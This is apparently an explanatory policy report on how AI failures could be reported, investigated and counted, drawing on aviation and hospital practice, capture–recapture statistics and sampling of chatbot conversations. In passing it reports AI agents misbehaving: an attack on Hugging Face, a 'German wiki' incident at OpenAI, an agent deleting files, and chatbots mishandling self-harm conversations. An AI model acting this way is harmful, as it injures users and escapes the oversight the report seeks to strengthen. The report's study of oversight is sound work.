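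It is much harder to show that the system has reduced accidents. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but over the same period airlines also adopted better collision warnings and flight simulators. The whole country got the reporting system at once, so there is no comparison group. There is good evidence that the system finds hazards and warns people who can fix them. It probably prevents some accidents, but nobody can say how many.

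### Proposals for AI

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. The agency would look for the root cause of an incident and recommend ways to prevent another. Companies would have to report certain incidents, and professionals and the public could report others voluntarily. CSET recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reporting because each misses incidents when used alone.

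Wei and Heim's RAND study of nine industries found that reporting systems rarely both help people learn from mistakes and hold companies accountable, because people stop volunteering information if it can lead to a fine. They suggest that AI may need separate systems. One could be a voluntary service like the FAA's, as Shrishak proposed in 2023. Another could take complaints from the public and let regulators order audits, as Raji and colleagues proposed in 2022. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers.

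These ideas have made little progress in law. Bills introduced in Congress in 2024 would have established or explored voluntary AI incident reporting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that does not regulate companies. They expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act creates an investigation board. The EU's AI Office can demand documents, as a board could, but it also imposes fines, and when investigating an accident it would have to judge its own performance.

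A board could have changed what the public learned in 2026. The terms of METR's investigation at OpenAI covered the Hugging Face attack but not the German wiki. A board with subpoena power could have demanded the records of both incidents and of any warnings staff had raised.

The cost of a board would be modest. The NTSB's highway office has a budget of about $11 million a year. METR's investigation used $400,000 of computing, so ten investigations of that size would add about $4 million. Finding qualified staff would be harder. A board might also have to make AI companies parties to its investigations, which would carry the same risk of undue influence.

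A board would also need evidence. After a fatal crash involving a Tesla, the NTSB recommended in 2017 that federal agencies define what data automated cars must record and make manufacturers record it. The NTSB still lists the lack of such a requirement as a problem. An AI board would need a rule that developers keep their agents' logs for a year or more. It would also need someone to tell it about incidents, because an agent's misbehaviour, unlike a plane crash, may be visible only to a few of the developer's employees.

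### What OpenAI insiders told Reuters

Insiders provided some of the most important information about OpenAI's German wiki incident. The outside researchers could show what the agents had written, but not what the company knew. Citing two unnamed people, Seetharaman and Satter reported in September 2026 that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the consequences of the Hugging Face attack.

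Four unnamed people also told them that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to look more closely at a broader pattern of such behaviour, and that others at the company, including legal advisers, had resisted. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident".

The claim that OpenAI already knew is well supported, because visits to the wiki by its staff suggest that someone there had found it by early July. The claim about resistance to a wider inquiry is less certain. Having four sources strengthens it, but readers can't tell what each of them saw or whether they had a grievance. OpenAI's denial covers only the legal team and one incident, whereas the sources described several people resisting a wider inquiry. A board could subpoena internal emails, which could settle this.

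### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees who report a problem risk losing their jobs. In May 2024 OpenAI released former employees from agreements that could have cost them their shares if they criticized the company. Laws now protect some employees of AI companies, but only for certain disclosures.

| | Who it protects | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can investigate |
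| EU whistleblower directive, for AI Act breaches since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and in some cases the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill | Employees and contractors | Violations of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal authorities, Congress or the company |

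SB 53 also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous way to report inside the company and to send them monthly updates. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of whistleblowers' reports. In Europe, the AI Office opened an anonymous online reporting channel in November 2025. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the federal bill in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it when SB 53 took effect.

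SB 53 would probably not have protected the people who spoke to Reuters, because it does not cover disclosures to journalists. Going to the attorney general instead would probably not have helped, since the wiki incident was far from the kind of catastrophic risk the law covers. The EU directive allows people to go to the press, for example if the authorities fail to act on a report in time, but the employee must have reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke the law. The federal bill comes closest to covering a worrying incident that breaks no law, though the danger would still have to be substantial.

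### Why AI employees are not like pilots

A pilot who descends too early sees the mountain and can describe the mistake without anyone's records. At an AI company, an agent's misbehavior may be recorded in one of millions of logs that nobody reads. An employee can report it only after finding the log or hearing about it from a colleague, so a confidential reporting service for AI employees would mostly collect failures that the company already knew about. Those reports would still be useful, because companies often know about failures they haven't published.

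Anonymity is also harder to protect for employees of AI companies than for pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, so NASA can usually hide who made a report by removing the name, airline and date. If only eight people at an AI company have seen a log, an accurate description of it narrows the search for the reporter to those eight.

The FAA can offer pilots immunity because it imposes the penalty they fear. Employees at AI companies mainly fear retaliation from their employer, and no agency can promise that a company won't quietly pass someone over for promotion. A law can forbid retaliation and let employees sue, but a lawsuit may take years.

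People who use AI at work are the closest equivalent to pilots. A programmer who watches an agent delete files, or a nurse who notices an invented drug dose in a summary, sees the failure directly. Both professions are large enough that a report would be hard to trace to one person. A neutral agency could collect their accounts much as NASA collects pilots' reports, provided the law overrode contracts that stop them from sharing what they saw.

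A confidential reporting service would work best alongside an investigation board when failures appear only in a developer's logs. An employee could then tell the board which records to request without copying them or proving anything. Because the board would get its evidence from the company, it could publish its findings without revealing that anyone had reported the problem.

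## Estimating the failures that nobody recorded

Confidential reports and accident investigations begin with a failure someone has noticed. To learn how many go unnoticed, researchers have to search a sample of ordinary activity. They have done this in hospitals for decades, and the results show that the number of recorded failures depends strongly on how people look for them.

### How much harm hospitals miss

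*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of finding harm caused by medical care among 795 randomly chosen adult patients at three large American hospitals in October 2004. The first was to collect the reports that staff had filed voluntarily, and the second was to search the discharge records by computer for certain codes. In the third, reviewers read each patient's chart for "triggers", such as an antidote or an abnormal test result, and investigated every trigger they found. A doctor had to confirm any harm the reviewers identified.

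| Method | Harmful events found | Share of all 393 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart review | 354 | 90% |
| Search of discharge codes | 35 | 9% |
| Voluntary reports | 4 | 1% |

Staff were no more likely to report severe harm, and they reported none of the eight events that contributed to a death. One hospital had 174 of the events but no voluntary reports, so a ranking based on reports would have ranked it safest.

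The organization that developed the chart review method helped pay for the study, and all the researchers had ties to that organization. But other studies also find that voluntary reports miss most harm. A 2016 review, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, concluded that voluntary reports capture about 4% of what this kind of chart review finds.

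Doctors report few harmful drug reactions either. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) combined 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers searched intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not. For specific serious reactions, the median was still 85%.

The share of adverse drug reactions that gets reported varies widely. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels off. Only 4% of the cases reached the national reporting programme. At one Australian centre, staff had reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions.

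A voluntary reporting system for AI would probably capture a few percent of failures at best when it starts. Doctors and nurses are trained to recognize harm, and many know where to report it, but most chatbot users have neither advantage. Even people who lose money seldom complain. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 4.8% of mass-market fraud victims go to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. A developer with few reports against it may therefore be no safer than its competitors.

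### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture–recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two lists. To count animals, biologists catch some, tag and release them, and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about 30% of the whole population. According to *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018), researchers have also used the method to estimate the number of faults in a large piece of software. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) cites other uses, including counting heroin users and road deaths.

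The formula is N = n1 × n2 / m, where N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, and m is the number of items on both.

Suppose one database has 120 AI incidents, another has 80, and 24 are in both. The larger database contains 24 of the smaller one's 80 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, there are 120 / 0.3 = 400 in total. The two databases together hold 120 + 80 − 24 = 176 different incidents, so 224 are in neither. Even if the method's assumptions hold, chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% range of roughly 280 to 500.

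The method assumes that:

- both lists cover the same kind of failure over the same period
- every entry is a real incident, and researchers can tell when two entries describe the same one
- being on one list does not change an incident's chance of being on the other
- every incident has the same chance of getting onto a given list

The table shows what happens to the estimate if the true total is 400 but something distorts the overlap.

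| Situation | Overlap | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 24 | 400 |
| Both lists draw on the same newspapers | 60 | 160 |
| Researchers fail to recognize six of the 24 matches | 18 | 533 |

Unequal chances of being recorded can cause an even larger error. Suppose there are 1,000 failures, of which 100 are dramatic and 900 are dull. Two independent databases each capture half of the dramatic failures and 1% of the dull ones. Each then has 59 entries, and about 25 appear in both. The formula gives 59 × 59 / 25, or about 139, an estimate that mostly covers the dramatic failures. The estimate completely omits any kind of failure that neither database can capture, such as bad advice that a user never recognizes as bad.

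With three or more lists, statisticians can correct for some of these problems. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) uses a model that allows for dependence between lists and for unequal chances of capture. It found a larger undercount than earlier studies had.

Nobody appears to have published a capture–recapture estimate of AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues cite the method but do not apply it. The two main databases are poorly suited to it because both rely on much the same news, and they contain too few cases of some harms to give a useful estimate. For chatbots and self-harm in 2025, the AI Incident Database had six individual cases and the OECD's monitor had three. The formula would give a total of six if all three were also in the AI Incident Database, but 18 if only one was.

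AI databases also need separate estimates for incidents and for people harmed, because an entry may describe one victim or thousands. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) makes a similar distinction, treating the number of unreported fatal incidents and the number of deaths in each as separate unknowns.

Waymo's school bus violations in Austin may suit the method better than news stories do, because the school district's cameras and Waymo's own detections are two different ways of observing the same streets. NHTSA could compare the two sets of records for the same buses and weeks, leaving out any violation that Waymo learned of from the district. The estimate might still be too low, since a blatant violation is probably easier for both to detect.

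### Separating harm from exposure

An analyst may be able to tell whether a harm is growing faster than the use of AI even without a good estimate of the total. In the framework by Mengesha and colleagues, the analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them to the risk, which events count as harm, and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and classifies the trend.

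| | Exposure is growing | Exposure is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

A direct count, such as one from compulsory crash reports, is the best evidence. If there isn't one, the analyst combines indirect figures or, if that isn't possible, asks experts for a plausible range. If the range spans more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, the analyst calls the trend "unclassifiable".

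In the study of chatbots and self-harm, the AI Incident Database's twelve matching entries for 2025 could represent anywhere from 10,014 to 110,025 cases, a range too wide to offer much guidance. Under the framework's rules, the analyst should not estimate a trend if either period has fewer than three matches. The database had only two for 2024, so it should not have been used to estimate a trend.

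Mengesha and colleagues therefore relied mainly on figures from OpenAI. The company had said that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had published how often its models gave undesirable responses in such conversations. Mengesha and colleagues applied both figures to all American chatbot users. The table reconstructs their calculation for three points in time. The number of users in July 2025 is interpolated.

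| | January 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American users per week | 34 million | 160 million | 243 million |
| Relevant conversations per week (0.15%) | 51,000 | 240,000 | 365,000 |
| Share with an undesirable response | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Undesirable responses per week | 31,000 | 144,000 | 29,000 |

Over the two full years, relevant conversations grew faster than undesirable responses. The framework classifies this trend as "mitigating", with medium confidence. Its statistical model gives that class a weight of 58.6%, compared with 31.6% for "unclassifiable" and 9.8% for "escalating".

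By these figures, undesirable responses rose until July 2025 and then fell by about 80% by December, after OpenAI introduced new models. At the end of 2025, there were slightly fewer undesirable responses per week than in January 2024, even though chatbots had seven times as many users. The yearly totals do not show the 2025 reversal, and Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot detect a reversal within a period.

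The improvement is only as certain as OpenAI's figures. OpenAI measured the response rates on conversations it considered challenging, so the rates in ordinary conversations were probably lower. Google, whose Gemini was the second most used chatbot, had published no comparable data by May 2026. The database does not independently confirm the rise in yearly harm, because its estimate of that rise also relies partly on a statement by OpenAI.

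The 58.6% is less precise than it looks because it depends on rough assumptions. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that the true amount of harm could be half or double their estimate, and that exposure could be off by a factor of 1.5. Their model also varies harm and exposure independently, although they calculated both from the same number of users. An error in that number would cancel out when they divide harm by exposure, so if OpenAI's response rates are right, the evidence that conversations became safer is stronger than 58.6% suggests.

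The framework's result was clearer for driverless cars, with a weight of 91% for "mitigating", because NHTSA's reports provide a direct count of crashes. Some of the fall in crashes per mile may come from the higher reporting threshold that took effect in June 2025. Mengesha and colleagues abstained on three other harms: cyberattacks on large financial firms, wrongful arrests based on facial recognition, and deepfake investment scams. For the arrests, nobody systematically records how many facial recognition searches state and local police run. They were right to abstain, and in doing so they identified a figure that lawmakers could require police to publish.

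### How health inspectors sample hospital patients

Mengesha and colleagues point out that some harms are too private or diffuse for incident reports. An outsider could measure them directly by counting the failures in a random sample of real conversations.

The inspector general of the US health department already does this with hospital patients. Its studies began after Congress passed a law in 2006 that required it to report on serious errors in hospitals. For HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022), the office worked as follows:

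1. It randomly selected 800 of the 1,076,344 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, who left hospital in October 2018.
2. It obtained complete medical records from the hospitals and excluded 30 patients, either because records were incomplete or because the hospital was under investigation for something else.
3. Nurses screened the remaining patients' 834 hospital stays for signs of harm. A second reviewer checked the stays in which they had found none.
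4. Doctors read the full records of 393 stays and decided whether harm had occurred, how severe it was and whether the hospital could have prevented it.

The doctors found harm in 25% of the 770 patients sampled. The margin of error is only about three percentage points, even though the sample included fewer than one in a thousand of the patients discharged that month. The review probably still missed some harm, because reviewers can find only what hospital staff wrote down.

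The office could then measure the hospitals' capture fraction by asking whether their systems had recorded the events it had found. Of 266 events, the hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the rest were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. A similar study in 2012 had found that hospitals captured only 14%. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* says hospitals often missed events because they defined harm too narrowly. Of the 94 events they captured, hospitals had to report 15 to federal or state agencies but reported only five.

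A random sample also avoids the main weakness of capture–recapture, because whether a conversation enters the sample doesn't depend on whether anyone noticed a failure in it. Researchers could therefore estimate a developer's capture fraction by checking what share of the sampled failures its monitors had flagged. This would work less well for news databases, which capture so few failures that a sample might not contain any they had recorded.

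### What sampling AI conversations would require

Outsiders have already obtained a large sample of ChatGPT conversations, though for a copyright lawsuit. On January 5, 2026, a federal judge upheld an order that OpenAI give 20 million conversations to the news publishers suing it. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI removed personal information and restricted copying and printing. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI calls the demand an invasion of its users' privacy but says it has complied.

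OpenAI had offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, but the court refused. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that when one side controls the search, the other may be unable to check whether the results are complete. A regulator would face the same problem if a developer searched its own logs for failures and handed over only the matches, because the developer would find mainly the kinds of failure it already expected.

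The publishers' sample is a poor basis for counting failures because it excludes business and education customers and anyone who reaches OpenAI's models through their own software. A court order also limits how the publishers may use it. A regulator would need its own legal right to draw a sample from a complete index of conversations and agent tasks, including the developer's internal use. Developers would have to keep the logs long enough for the regulator to sample them, and record the model version with each one.

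Nobody could read a million conversations, so the regulator would need to screen them with software and then check a sample of those the software didn't flag. Suppose the software flags 10,000 conversations and reviewers confirm 300 failures. The reviewers also read 20,000 randomly chosen conversations from the 990,000 that weren't flagged, and find eight failures. That suggests about 396 failures in the unflagged group, for a total of about 700, or seven per 10,000 conversations. Without the random sample, the regulator would have missed more than half. The estimate of the total is rough, with a range of about 470 to 1,080. At two minutes per conversation, reading all 30,000 would take 1,000 hours, or about six months for one person.

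Privacy would be a serious problem, since most of the people in the sample would never have agreed to take part. Removing names would reduce the problem but also prevent the regulator from finding out what happened next. A log may show that a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, but not whether the user followed it. The developer could forward an invitation from the regulator to a random group of users, who could choose whether to answer questions.

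To detect some failures, such as delusions that develop over weeks, the regulator would instead have to sample users and follow each one's history. People who run downloadable models on their own computers may leave no logs that the regulator could sample.

A sample of one million conversations has only about a 1% chance of including a failure that happens once in 100 million. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face could easily be that rare. Regulators would still depend on victims, employees and the developer's own monitoring to discover such an intrusion.
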